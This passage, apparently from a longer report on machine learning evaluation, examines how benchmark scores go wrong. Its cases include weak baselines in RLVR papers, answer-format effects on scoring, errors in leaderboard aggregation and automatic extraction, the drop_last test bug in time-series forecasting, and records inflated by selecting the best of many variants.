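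Chandak and colleagues found low baselines in most of the seven RLVR papers they examined in 2025. Without rerunning anything, they compared each paper's baseline with the official scores or with those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). *A Sober Look* had tested many models under one protocol, with settings tuned for each model.

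Two of the seven papers attracted particular attention. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that training could greatly improve a model from the Qwen family even with random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) reported a large gain from training on a single maths problem. Both used MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

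| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Baseline in the RLVR paper | Baseline in the standardised rerun | Gain claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (random rewards) | 49.4% | 64.3% | 21.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (one training example) | 36.0% | 51.7% | 37.6 points |

In both cases the rerun baseline is about 15 points higher. For a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the random-reward paper reports 41.6%, while the rerun gives 64.6%. The 64.3% is in line with two other RLVR papers from 2025, on methods called Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, which report 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model.

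If we simply swap in the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from one example falls from 37.6 to 21.9. Graphcore Research's blog summary, *Spurious Rewards*, also notes that the corrected baseline doesn't account for all of the claimed gain.

This subtraction isn't quite fair, though, because the score before training comes from one evaluator and the score after training from another. A better evaluation might raise both scores, and if it added 15 points to each, the original gain would be correct. Published numbers can't show whether this is the case, so someone has to test both versions of the model under the better protocol.

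Hochlehnert's group did that for other methods that start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 64.3% to 76.9% with SimpleRL-Zoo, 76.5% with LIMR and 79.4% with Oat-Zero. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which anyone could already download, scored higher under the same protocol, at 82.9%.

### New scores that become old baselines

The same rerun also found errors in the scores of newly trained models, which later papers will copy as baselines. Several groups had started from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and reported large gains on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later tested some of the same models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaging over 32 attempts.

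| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Developers | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7% | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The two reruns agree better with each other than with the developers' numbers. The clearest case is Open-RS3, whose gain over the starting model seemed very large but shrinks to one point. DeepScaleR keeps most of its lead, and Hochlehnert and colleagues considered it the only one of these methods with a robust gain across benchmarks.

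Part of the explanation is chance. On a 30-problem test, each problem is worth 3.3 points, and repeated runs of the same model had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A group that ran its model only once could publish a lucky score that later runs would not reproduce. Hardware also matters, since the same model's average on AIME differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. When an author copies such a score and runs the new method on another machine, the two numbers may differ for reasons unrelated to either method.

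Developers sometimes report lower scores than a rerun finds. Tu and colleagues got 51.6% for DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose developers reported 50%. For a small Nemotron model, the developers' figure was 8.7 points higher than the rerun on one maths benchmark and 6.4 points lower on another. Exaggeration by developers would not explain the lower figures. Tu and colleagues put such mixed results down partly to changes in prompts and in versions of the test data.

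### Which baseline is the right one?

In June 2025, the Spurious Rewards team answered the doubts about the baseline in its random-reward experiment. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reported that the results held across several prompts, but it also showed how unstable the baseline is. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, although the model had no way to run Python. That takes it from 49.4% to 64.4%, almost exactly the rerun figure.

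They then replaced the instructions with meaningless placeholder text. The untrained model scored 19.4 points higher with this text than with Qwen's default prompt, and also scored higher than with the prompt from Hochlehnert's evaluation.

If nonsense text can beat the standardised prompt, then neither 64.3% nor 49.4% is the model's true score. MATH-500 doesn't prescribe a prompt, so the team's 49.4%, like the two Claude scores on GPQA Diamond, may be correct for the settings used. But the team's 21.4-point gain from random rewards means much less when changing the prompt, with no training, gives nearly as much.

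Chandak and colleagues concede that their comparisons aren't entirely fair either, because some official Qwen scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the RLVR papers' prompts had none.

Rerunning two models with the same prompt and settings can still favour one of them. Many language models are meant to be prompted through a *chat template*, a fixed wrapper that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official template sharply lowers the scores of untrained Qwen models. Training with rewards then largely brings Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template. Hochlehnert's group found that models already trained to follow instructions instead do worse without the template. The group recommends choosing the settings separately for each model, which is fairer but gives the person doing the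 rerun more room to favour their own model.

In the one-example paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that for some training examples the improvement may come mainly from fixing the format of the answers, and that this also accounts for a large part of the gain from training on the full dataset. They maintain that some examples do more than fix the format.

Neither dispute led to a withdrawal. The February 2026 revision of the random-reward paper still gives the gain as 21.4 points, but presents it as a warning. Shao and colleagues conclude that large gains on Qwen models can appear without any improvement in ability, and that researchers should test their methods on other model families, where random rewards often had no effect.

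Why random rewards work is still unsettled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists three explanations. The training algorithm may amplify behaviors the model already has, such as writing out code. The model may also have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Finally, the effect may depend on how strong the model is. The studies behind these explanations used different prompts, training settings and models, so their results are hard to compare.

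### Rescoring saved answers

If a method's developers keep the model's answers, anyone can score them again. This takes less work than rerunning the method and is more informative than copying its score. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored answers to measure how much of a gain from RLVR is only a change of format.

Scoring code for language models has to find the final answer in a longer text. Much of this code looks for a box, mathematical typesetting that many models learn to put around their result. In one of Lyu's examples, a question about a runner's average speed, the untrained model writes that the correct answer is B, and the trained model writes B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes counts the first as wrong.

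Lyu generated answers from models before and after training and scored the same answers twice, first with programs from public code and then with a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either form. On 500 science questions from a test called ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points under one of the public programs and 9.8 under Lyu's. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from answer format. To check that the new program wasn't producing this result, Lyu had other language models read a sample of the answers without being told which model had written them, and their readings put the share at 77%.

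The choice of public program also mattered. Across programs, the largest and smallest gains on identical answers to the same benchmark typically differed by 15 points. Two groups could therefore both rerun a baseline carefully with respectable code and still publish quite different improvements.

Deducting 82% from every published gain would be wrong. Lyu wrote the prompts, applied some of the programs to benchmarks that their developers hadn't used them for, and didn't try to reproduce any published score. For a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from format. The effect was also close to zero on MATH-500 for the programs that read only boxed answers, because both versions of the models already boxed nearly all their answers. So Lyu's result doesn't directly explain the 15-point differences in the MATH-500 baselines, which came from other prompts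 and set-ups.

Rescoring can't repair a badly tuned baseline such as BPMF either, since the poor tuning has already affected the answers. It can separate a fault in the scoring from a fault in the method without any new training. Lyu's rescoring ran on an ordinary processor. But rescoring requires the individual answers, and a comparison table gives only their average score. Chandak and colleagues had asked researchers in 2025 to publish each model's individual outputs along with its score.

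## What happens to a number when an aggregator site lists it?

A comparison table leaves out the individual answers behind a score, but it has a caption, footnotes and the scores of rival methods. Aggregator sites drop most of this context when they list the score.

Suppose the NewLeaf paper's table has three rows. OldLeaf scores 81.2, and NewLeaf scores 83.0 ± 0.4 over three training runs. The third row, NewLeaf-L, scores 84.1, and a footnote explains that this version also learned from 50,000 photographs outside LeafTest. An aggregator would probably list the paper like this:

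| Task | Dataset | Metric | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | LeafTest | Accuracy | NewLeaf-L | 84.1 |

Everything in this row is correct, but it omits that NewLeaf-L had extra photographs and that without them the gain over OldLeaf was only 1.8 points.

### From a table to a row

Volunteers can fill in leaderboard rows by hand, and since 2019 researchers have been writing programs to do it. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) compares ten of these methods. Papers with Code put one of them, AxCell (2020), into production, so it directly affected what researchers saw.

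The program first has to find the right table, because a paper may also have tables of dataset sizes, settings and *ablations* (experiments that remove part of a method to see how much it contributes). AxCell sorted tables into leaderboards, ablations and irrelevant ones. But authors often describe the evaluation protocol outside the table. If the NewLeaf group mentions only in its experiments section that it allowed five guesses per photograph, the number in the table looks like ordinary single-guess accuracy.

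Next, the program identifies what each number measures. AxCell labelled every cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a cited model or something else. It then searched the paper for passages that explained each cell, and linked each number to the most likely leaderboard in its existing list. Such programs usually output a record with four fields: task, dataset, metric and score. The record has no field for the data split, the prompt or the number of guesses, so scores measured under different rules can have identical labels.

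The program also has to choose which value to keep, and most programs keep only a paper's best score on each leaderboard. One from 2019 looked for numbers in bold, which authors tend to use for their best results. AxCell discarded the scores of cited models and all but the best of the paper's own. The error bars are dropped too, and the score kept is the one most likely to have benefited from luck or extra training data.

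*MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) gives an idea of how much is left out when only the best results are recorded. An earlier dataset had 295 best results from 43 papers. *MetaLead* recorded every result in the same papers except those in figures, for a total of 3,568. More than half of these (1,919) were baselines.

The site must next merge different names for the same metric or dataset. Authors write "ROUGE-2" or "Rg-2" for the same metric, and may refer to a new dataset by both a short and a long name. If the site treats two spellings as two datasets, it splits one leaderboard into two, each with its own state of the art. If it merges names too readily, it ranks scores from different tests against each other.

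Finally, the site sorts the rows by score. Without error bars, a lead of 0.1 points puts a method in first place just as a lead of 5 points would.

### Papers with Code, 2018 to 2025

Papers with Code started in 2018 as a community project that linked machine learning papers to their code and results, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). It accepted scores from any source. The online course provider Coursera reports that Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, once said it had more than 1,500 leaderboards. The archive that Zhao and colleagues downloaded for their 2024 study had 7,539 leaderboards.

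Registered users could add, change or delete scores with minimal review. Zhao and colleagues corrected 45 leaderboards this way. Some of the faults they found were obvious. Someone had filed HumanEval, a test of programming ability, under "Image Classification", and a leaderboard for a dataset called MemexQA had the same record twice. Eighty leaderboards had no scores, including one for question answering on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

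Faults like these are unlikely to mislead anyone who knows the field. A wrong number under the right heading is harder to notice, and nobody knows how many the site had. Zhao and colleagues studied how leaderboards operate but didn't estimate the share of incorrect scores.

Papers with Code made it easy to trace a number to its source. All 566 of its leaderboards for foundation models linked the models to a publication, code or a website, compared with 67% of the leaderboards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and 52% of those on GitHub. But almost none of the Papers with Code leaderboards had information about maintainers or past versions, so readers generally couldn't find out whether a score had changed since they last looked.

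Facebook, now Meta, bought the site and later stopped maintaining it. It shut down in July 2025, though its data stayed public. Hugging Face announced that it would continue the project on its own platform, but with a narrower scope. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its platform and to work with the evaluation software it supports. Hugging Face also had no tool for extracting tables from papers. Outsiders can rerun a public model, so its score is easier to check, but the rule excludes any method whose developers published only a paper.

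### The relaunch, and who checks the entries now

In May 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face's open-source team launched a new Papers with Code at a new address. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards. A week after the launch, the site had about 3,000 scores, according to Rogge's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). When someone submits a paper, AI adds the task, the methods, a link to the code and the scores. Each benchmark page also has a button that copies the ranking as an image for social media, without links to the papers behind the scores.

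In June 2026, Rogge wrote in *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, that "for now I'm the one verifying results". At that point the agents had read only high-impact papers, such as those on the Qwen models. One person can probably keep up with a few thousand scores, but not with the scores from the tens of thousands of papers the old site covered.

Rogge doesn't explain what the verification involves. With thousands of scores from large models, it presumably means comparing each entry with the paper, not running the model again. That would catch a copying error, but not a score that the paper itself got wrong. (Hugging Face's model pages have a separate badge for scores from runs on its own servers, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.)

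### How often extraction goes wrong

Researchers test extraction programs by comparing the extracted records with a reference set. A record counts as correct only if every field is correct. *Precision* is the share of extracted records that are correct, *recall* is the share of reference records that the program found, and F1 balances the two, as it does for ROUGE.

The position paper by Timmer and colleagues collected results from earlier tests. On records from Papers with Code, AxCell had 37.4% precision and 23.2% recall, even though it could choose from a list of known leaderboards. GPT-4 did better on the 43 papers that MetaLead later reused, with 56.0% precision and 54.5% recall, compared with 13.7% recall for AxCell.

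The MetaLead test was harder because the models had to extract every result, not only the best, and fill in six fields for each. These included separate fields for the training and test datasets, and one for whether the result was a baseline, the proposed method or a variation of it. The table gives F1 scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best when the models could choose from lists of known tasks, datasets and metrics.

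| F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | With lists | Without lists |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Task | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| Training dataset | 81.6 | 68.4 |
| Test dataset | 81.6 | 64.6 |
| Metric | 81.3 | 63.8 |
| Complete record | 48.9 | 25.5 |

The model usually found the numbers but often attached the wrong description to them. Without lists, another model, o4-mini, had the highest F1 on complete records, 30.0. Even with lists, Gemini 2.5 Pro recreated fewer than half of the 283 leaderboards that human annotators had built from the same papers.

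The figures make some of these errors look worse than they are. Some models wrote "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" where the reference had "CoNLL-2003 English", and the strict comparison counts that as a mistake. A person would understand either name, but this sort of difference can split one leaderboard into two on a site that builds its leaderboards automatically.

The papers themselves cause some of the trouble. One of the 43 calls a method a baseline in the text but labels it "Ours" in the table. Another introduces four versions of a network without making clear which is the main one. GPT-4.1 recognised 90% of baselines but labelled about 24% of proposed methods as variations. MetaLead doesn't record method names. Timmer and colleagues would like to add them, but point to an earlier study in which human annotators rarely agreed exactly when labelling model architectures.

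Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are from 2025, and newer models copy numbers almost perfectly. The evidence comes from a leaderboard that also uses extraction to look for weak baselines.

### 885 papers on graph learning

Graph machine learning makes predictions about networks, such as molecules (atoms joined by bonds) or papers that cite each other. Ritzert (2026) built an automatic aggregator for this field, described in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*. By 15 October 2026 it had 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

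Ritzert found the papers by starting from a few well-known ones and following citations in both directions. A language model classifies each paper as graph learning or not from its title and abstract. The program then downloads the paper's source files, where tables are easier to read than in a PDF. A second model, a compact version of Google's Gemma 4, matches tables to datasets using the introduction, the experiments section, and the caption, first row and first column of every table. It then extracts the results one dataset at a time, including standard deviations, and skips ablations. Further checks reject results whose task, metric or data split doesn't match the leaderboard. Processing the whole collection takes about three days on two data-centre graphics cards.

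Unlike AxCell, this program keeps baseline scores. If 20 papers test the same old method on the same dataset, all 20 scores can appear on one page, so a reader can see which papers reported an unusually low score.

Ritzert used this to measure how often a paper lists a score for a method when another paper had already published a significantly better one. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% did so at least once. This can happen when authors copy an outdated number or rerun the baseline carelessly.

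To measure how much this matters, Ritzert calculated how far the better score would move a method towards the state of the art:

share of the gap closed = |reported score − best published score| / |reported score − state of the art|

Suppose a paper reports 76.4 for OldLeaf on LeafTest when another has published 81.2, and the state of the art is 83.0. The better score closes 4.8 points of the 6.6-point gap to the state of the art, or 73%. In Ritzert's data, the better score closed at least half the gap in 38.5% of cases. That figure ranged from 26.2% on citation networks to 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark (LRGB). The paper that introduced LRGB had reported too low a score for the graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple standard method that is the state of the art on one of LRGB's datasets. Ritzert and three colleagues had shown in 2023 that low baselines on LRGB exaggerated the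 gains of newer transformer networks.

The collection also shows how some methods compare with a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a plain neural network that ignores the connections in the graph. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, a small older dataset, no graph method beat the best MLP score on record. Ritzert used the best score from any year, so some of these papers came out too early to include it. But a comparison table with a weaker MLP would have hidden how little the graph adds on this dataset.

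### How far to trust the 67.1%

The 67.1% comes from a lenient test of what counts as significantly better. When both papers give standard deviations, Ritzert uses a standard significance test at the 5% level. When neither does, any difference counts, and around one in five recent papers gives no standard deviations. Ritzert also doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, and the average paper in the collection contributes 31 results. If a paper made 30 independent comparisons between equally good experiments, each with a 2.5% chance of coming out significantly worse by luck, there would be a 53% chance of at least one such result.

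The share of individual results is therefore more informative. Of all the results that Ritzert could compare, 16.8% were significantly worse than an earlier score. That is well above the 2.5% that chance would produce in a single comparison, although chance accounts for more than 2.5% here because each result is compared with the best of possibly many published scores. The share rises to 24.8% if we also count better scores that appeared after the paper.

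Extraction errors also affect the figure, but miscopied digits contribute little. Ritzert gave six language models a table with 26 methods tested on a social network dataset, and every number they extracted was right. Three of the models skipped the same nine rows, apparently because they treated variants of a method as ablations. Across ten papers, the numbers differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons between pairs of models, excluding one dataset with inconsistent units.

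Omitted rows are much more common. On ten papers with hand-labelled results, the full program had 99.2% precision and 63.9% recall, so it missed more than a third of the results. About 20% of papers at the main machine learning conferences also have no source files for the program to read. These omissions probably lower the 67.1%, because the program can't count a better score that it never recorded.

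The program treats the method names "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method, and Ritzert generally trusts authors to choose a new name when they change a method substantially. But researchers don't agree on whether a GCN with *skip connections* (shortcuts between layers) is still a GCN. If one paper's GCN has them and another's doesn't, the second paper appears to have a weak baseline because it tested a different network.

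The program can also merge results from different evaluation protocols, which Ritzert describes as hard even for humans to tell apart. The 99.2% precision is a poor measure of this problem, because Ritzert calculated it after removing the rows already known to be incompatible.

The LRGB case and the 16.8% make it likely that weak baselines are common in this field, but the 67.1% doesn't measure the share of papers with a badly run baseline.

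### Spreading errors and exposing them

An aggregator that keeps only the best of several published scores for a method tends to preserve the most inflated one, even if it copies every number correctly.

Ritzert's comparison has a similar problem, because the standard for each method is its best published score, even if that score is wrong. If a collection like this included both scores for the knowledge graph method KBAT, it would list the corrected 0.157 as the weak result, even though the 0.518 came from leaked test data. A significantly better score elsewhere is a reason to compare the two papers, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

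An aggregator can reveal disagreements that no single paper shows. For example, a page listing the MovieLens 10M scores for matrix factorization, whatever name each paper used for it, would have shown how widely the scores differed. A site like Papers with Code, which kept mainly the best result for each paper's own method, would have been less likely to reveal this. Listing baselines makes a leaderboard longer and harder to read, but a site without baselines can spread errors and do little to expose them.

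There is some evidence that a maintained leaderboard helps keep baselines up to date. A smaller share of papers had an outdated baseline on the datasets of the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), whose organisers maintain a leaderboard by hand. Ritzert's explanation is that authors can easily look up the best scores there. This is plausible, but OGB also supplies fixed data splits and official scoring code, which should make scores from different papers agree more closely even if nobody consults the leaderboard. The share was also lower on LRGB, but Ritzert notes that this benchmark is relatively recent, so other researchers have had less time to publish better scores for the same methods.

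## What happens when later methods are tuned to beat a wrong score?

An aggregator that keeps the best of several published scores sets the target for later work on that benchmark. If the score is wrong, a sound new method may fall short of it. Its developers might give up, keep trying variants until one beats it by chance, or adopt the mistake themselves. The last of these is well documented in time series forecasting, where many groups tested their methods for years with the same faulty line of code.

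### A test that left out the last batch

In long-term forecasting, a method takes a series of past measurements and predicts the next few hundred. ETTh1, a small and popular benchmark, contains hourly measurements of seven quantities from an electricity transformer, including its oil temperature. A method might predict the next 96 hours, then move forward one hour and predict again. Each stretch of past measurements, together with the hours to be predicted, is a *window*. The score is the *mean squared error* (MSE), which is the film-rating benchmark's RMSE without the final square root, so lower is better.

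ETTh1's test period lasts four 30-day months, or 2,880 hours. It has 2,880 − 96 + 1 = 2,785 windows for a 96-hour forecast, one for each possible starting hour. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists a test size of 2,881, which also gives 2,785 after subtracting the 96 hours.

Programs process windows in groups called *batches*, and the last batch is usually incomplete. A setting named `drop_last` determines whether the program discards that batch. Discarding it does little harm during training, because the program shuffles the windows before each pass and leaves out different ones each time. But during testing, the discarded windows are left out of the score.

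The test code of Informer, a forecasting network from 2021, had drop_last switched on, and later groups built on that code. The number of lost windows is the remainder after dividing the total by the batch size. For ETTh1, this gives:

| Test batch size | Windows lost, 96-hour forecasts (of 2,785) | Windows lost, 720-hour forecasts (of 2,161) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 1 | 17 |
| 128 | 97 | 113 |
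| 256 | 225 | 113 |
| 512 | 225 | 113 |
| 1,024 | 737 | 113 |

A group that tested in batches of 32 lost one test window, while a group that used batches of 512 lost 225, or 8% of the test. Batch size should normally affect speed and memory during testing, not the score. With this bug, two people could test the same trained model on the same data and get different results.

The bug also tended to improve scores. *SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that large batches improved results significantly on ETTh1 and its sister dataset ETTh2, but had a fairly minor effect elsewhere. Larger datasets lose a smaller share of their windows. On Electricity, which records the consumption of 321 customers, a batch size of 128 loses 45 of 5,165 windows at the 96-hour horizon, less than 1%.

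For a given model, discarding windows lowers the average error only if the discarded windows are harder than the rest. If the program reads the windows in chronological order, it always discards the latest ones. These are furthest from the training data, which may be why they are harder.

### One method before and after the fix

SparseTSF is a forecasting model with fewer than 1,000 adjustable numbers, where rival networks have millions. Lin and colleagues knew about the bug when they published the model. They kept the affected scores in their main table, mentioned the problem in a footnote, and put corrected scores in an appendix table. The following figures are averages over the four horizons (96, 192, 336 and 720 hours) for SparseTSF and three rivals, the similarly small FITS and DLinear and the larger network PatchTST.

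| Average MSE, with the bug → corrected | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseTSF | 0.394 → 0.406 | 0.316 → 0.344 | 0.163 → 0.165 | 0.404 → 0.412 |
| FITS | 0.410 → 0.417 | 0.330 → 0.335 | 0.165 → 0.173 | 0.421 → 0.421 |
| PatchTST | 0.413 → 0.424 | 0.331 → 0.343 | 0.159 → 0.164 | 0.391 → 0.402 |
| DLinear | 0.412 → 0.444 | 0.389 → 0.409 | 0.166 → 0.167 | 0.433 → 0.435 |

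The correction raises SparseTSF's error by about 9% on ETTh2, 3% on ETTh1, and less than 2% on the two larger datasets, Electricity and Traffic. On ETTh1 it still has the lowest error at every horizon, although its lead at 336 hours shrinks from 0.018 to 0.002. On ETTh2 it had also led at all four horizons, but FITS now has a lower error at each of them, and SparseTSF drops from first to fourth at 96 hours. PatchTST still has the best average on Electricity and Traffic.

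Lin and colleagues write that the corrected results agree with the conclusions of the main table, which is fair for three of the datasets. Their main claim is that SparseTSF ranks in the top two in all 16 combinations of dataset and horizon. After the correction, it does so in 14, and both exceptions are on ETTh2.

A rough calculation shows how so few windows could change the order. SparseTSF used a batch size of 256 for small datasets, so the 96-hour test on ETTh2 lost 225 windows and kept 2,560. Its error was 0.267 without those windows and 0.294 with them. If the same trained model had produced both figures, its average error on the 225 windows would be

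(2,785 × 0.294 − 2,560 × 0.267) / 225 ≈ 0.60

That is more than twice its error on the rest.

The bug doesn't explain every change in the table, because the corrected scores come from new runs. Lin and colleagues reran FITS with settings they chose for a fair comparison, and took the other corrected baselines from reruns by the FITS team. DLinear's error on ETTh2 at 96 hours, for example, fell from 0.338 to 0.282, although including the harder windows should have raised it.

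Some scores in the corrected table may not have been corrected. TimesNet, another baseline, has the same score in both tables for all 16 combinations. *PSformer* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) prints the same 16 numbers and labels them as coming from code that drops the last batch. TimesNet may have been run with a batch size that lost almost no data, or someone may have copied the old scores into the new table.

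Some independent evidence supports the corrected order of SparseTSF and FITS. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) reproduces another group's comparison, in which every method had the same 720 steps of history. As in the corrected table, FITS has the lower error on ETTh2 (0.334 against 0.345) and SparseTSF has the lower error on ETTh1 (0.406 against 0.419).

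### Keeping the bug to match the record

The bug became known when FITS documented it in its code repository. TFB, a 2024 benchmark for comparing forecasting methods, also documented it. Some groups, including Shi and colleagues, have since switched drop_last off for testing.

Some forecasting code still drops the last test batch. In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of 16 forecasting models. Nine score every test window, and a tenth has the drop setting switched on but loses nothing because it tests one window at a time. The other six drop the last batch by default. Five of these are FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch, and Amplifier's code was updated as recently as March 2026. The sixth repository was last updated before the bug became known. The audit concentrated on small, efficient models and wasn't a random sample, so it doesn't show how common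 the bug is in forecasting as a whole.

For four of those five, the code alone doesn't show whether the developers know about the problem. The xPatch developers do know about it, since they call it the "drop-last trick" in their documentation. They explain there that the default setting keeps it to match published baselines, and they point to separate results without it.

An uncorrected score gives researchers a reason to keep the bug, because a real improvement can look worse when it is scored correctly. On ETTh2 at 336 hours, SparseTSF's published error with the bug is 0.312, while the best corrected error in the appendix is 0.355, from FITS. A new method that scored every window and cut the best corrected error by 5% would get about 0.337, which would look 8% worse than 0.312. To match 0.312 while scoring every window, a method would have to cut the best corrected error by 12%.

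A group in this position can rerun every baseline, which takes time, or use the faulty test for its own method too. The second option can still be unfair, because the test drops the last batch and the batch size determines which windows are left out. For a fair comparison, the group would also need to match the batch sizes used for the published baselines.

*PSformer*, which introduces another forecasting network, takes a third approach: its appendix labels each extra baseline according to whether its test dropped the last batch. Wang and colleagues reran PatchTST and a model called PDF with every window included, but they copied the scores of Time-LLM, a method built on a large language model, because rerunning it would have taken too much computing power. On ETTh2, Time-LLM's average error is 0.334 and PSformer's is 0.338. The label lets readers see that Time-LLM's small lead may come from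 the missing windows.

The same paper also contains a much bigger discrepancy. Its main table gives PatchTST an average error of 0.468 on ETTh1, copied from the paper on another model, iTransformer. In the appendix rerun, PatchTST gets 0.419. PSformer scores 0.397, so its lead is 0.071 in the main table and 0.022 in the appendix. Dropped batches can't be the reason, since including the harder windows should have raised PatchTST's error in the rerun.

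A more likely reason is the amount of history each model reads, which Wang and colleagues fixed at 512 steps for the rerun. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that giving a model called CycleNet 720 hours of history instead of 96 lowered its error on road traffic data from 0.486 to 0.406. They note that the effect of history length is often larger than the gap between competing models. The dropped batch is therefore one of several reasons forecasting scores from different papers don't match, and a minor one on the larger datasets.

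### When nobody can repeat the mistake

Forecasters could copy the bug because it was in shared code. If a record is wrong because of a typing error or fabrication in one paper, other groups have no faulty code to copy and have to beat the number some other way.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 test items, and the best existing method would get 80% of such items right in the long run. Its paper reports 84% by mistake. Another group then develops a method with a true accuracy of 82%. Its score on any particular 1,000 items will vary by chance, with a standard error of

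√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of items. This gives 1.26 points for the 80% method and 1.21 for the 82% method. The correct record of 80% is about 1.65 standard errors below the new method's true accuracy, so the new method would beat it on 95% of such tests. The false record is equally far above, and the new method would beat it only 5% of the time.

| True accuracy of the new method | Chance of passing 80% | Chance of passing 84% | Chance that at least one of 20 independent variants passes 84% |
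|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.08% | 2% |
| 81% | 79% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 82% | 95% | 5% | 64% |
| 83% | 99% | 20% | 99% |

The last column shows what happens if a group keeps trying. It might train its method 20 times with different random starting points or slightly different settings, none of which changes the true accuracy. With a true accuracy of 82%, the chance that at least one variant beats the false record is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A variant that beats it scores at least 2 points above its true accuracy, and about 2.5 points above on average.

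If the group reports that variant as an ordinary single run, the next record will be about 84.5%. Even if somebody later corrects the original typing error, the new record would remain, because the variant did answer that many items correctly. Rescoring its saved answers would confirm the number.

A group that chooses the best of 20 variants by their test scores breaks the rule against tuning on the test set. It can do this even when the test set is secret, if it can submit often enough.

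The 64% assumes that the 20 scores are independent, but the variants are tested on the same items, so their scores are correlated. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, used an earlier study of leading image classifiers to estimate a correlation of 0.36 between any two of them. With that correlation, the chance that at least one of the 20 variants passes would fall from 64% to about 41%. For near-copies with a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 14%. Any variant that did pass would still have a score at least 2 points above its true accuracy.

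On the knowledge graph benchmark FB15k-237, TuckER looked poor beside the faulty scores of CapsE and KBAT until Sun and colleagues retested it and found that its score held up. Anyone who judged new methods against those two faulty scores would have rejected TuckER and other properly measured methods.

### Records that are too high without an error

A record can also be too high when every score is reported correctly, as with the luckiest of the 20 groups on LeafTest. In the 1,000-item example, a method with a true accuracy of 80% has a 0.08% chance of scoring above 84%. Among about 900 independent methods of that quality, there is an even chance that at least one will do so. A single typing error can therefore raise a record as much as testing hundreds of methods and reporting their scores correctly.

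But popular contests do get hundreds of attempts. Møllersen and Holsbø imagine a contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but among 1,000 independent entrants there is an 18% chance that at least one does. If that happened, the contest would appear to have produced a program that can predict coin flips.

They also simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 3,000 items. The best score was 91.7% on average. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, which would count as significantly better than 90% in an ordinary comparison, had only a 10% chance of reaching that score. A record produced by luck can therefore lead researchers to reject better methods, just as a false one does.

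The best score is less inflated under more realistic assumptions. When the classifiers differed in quality and tended to get the same items right, the best score was 91.0%, which overstated the best method's accuracy by 1 point instead of 1.7. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest that records are less inflated in mature fields, where most teams use variants of the same model. Larger test sets also reduce the inflation. With the original assumptions, the best score averaged 92.9% on 1,000 items and just under 91% on 10,000.

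In a 2024 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, 3,558 teams predicted obesity levels. A correction lowered the winning accuracy from 91.2% to 90.5%. The true accuracy is unknown, and in simulations the correction still gave values that were somewhat too high.

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. Singh and colleagues (2025) report that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a platform where people compare chatbots, then released the best. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being evidence that its models are better than a particular rival.

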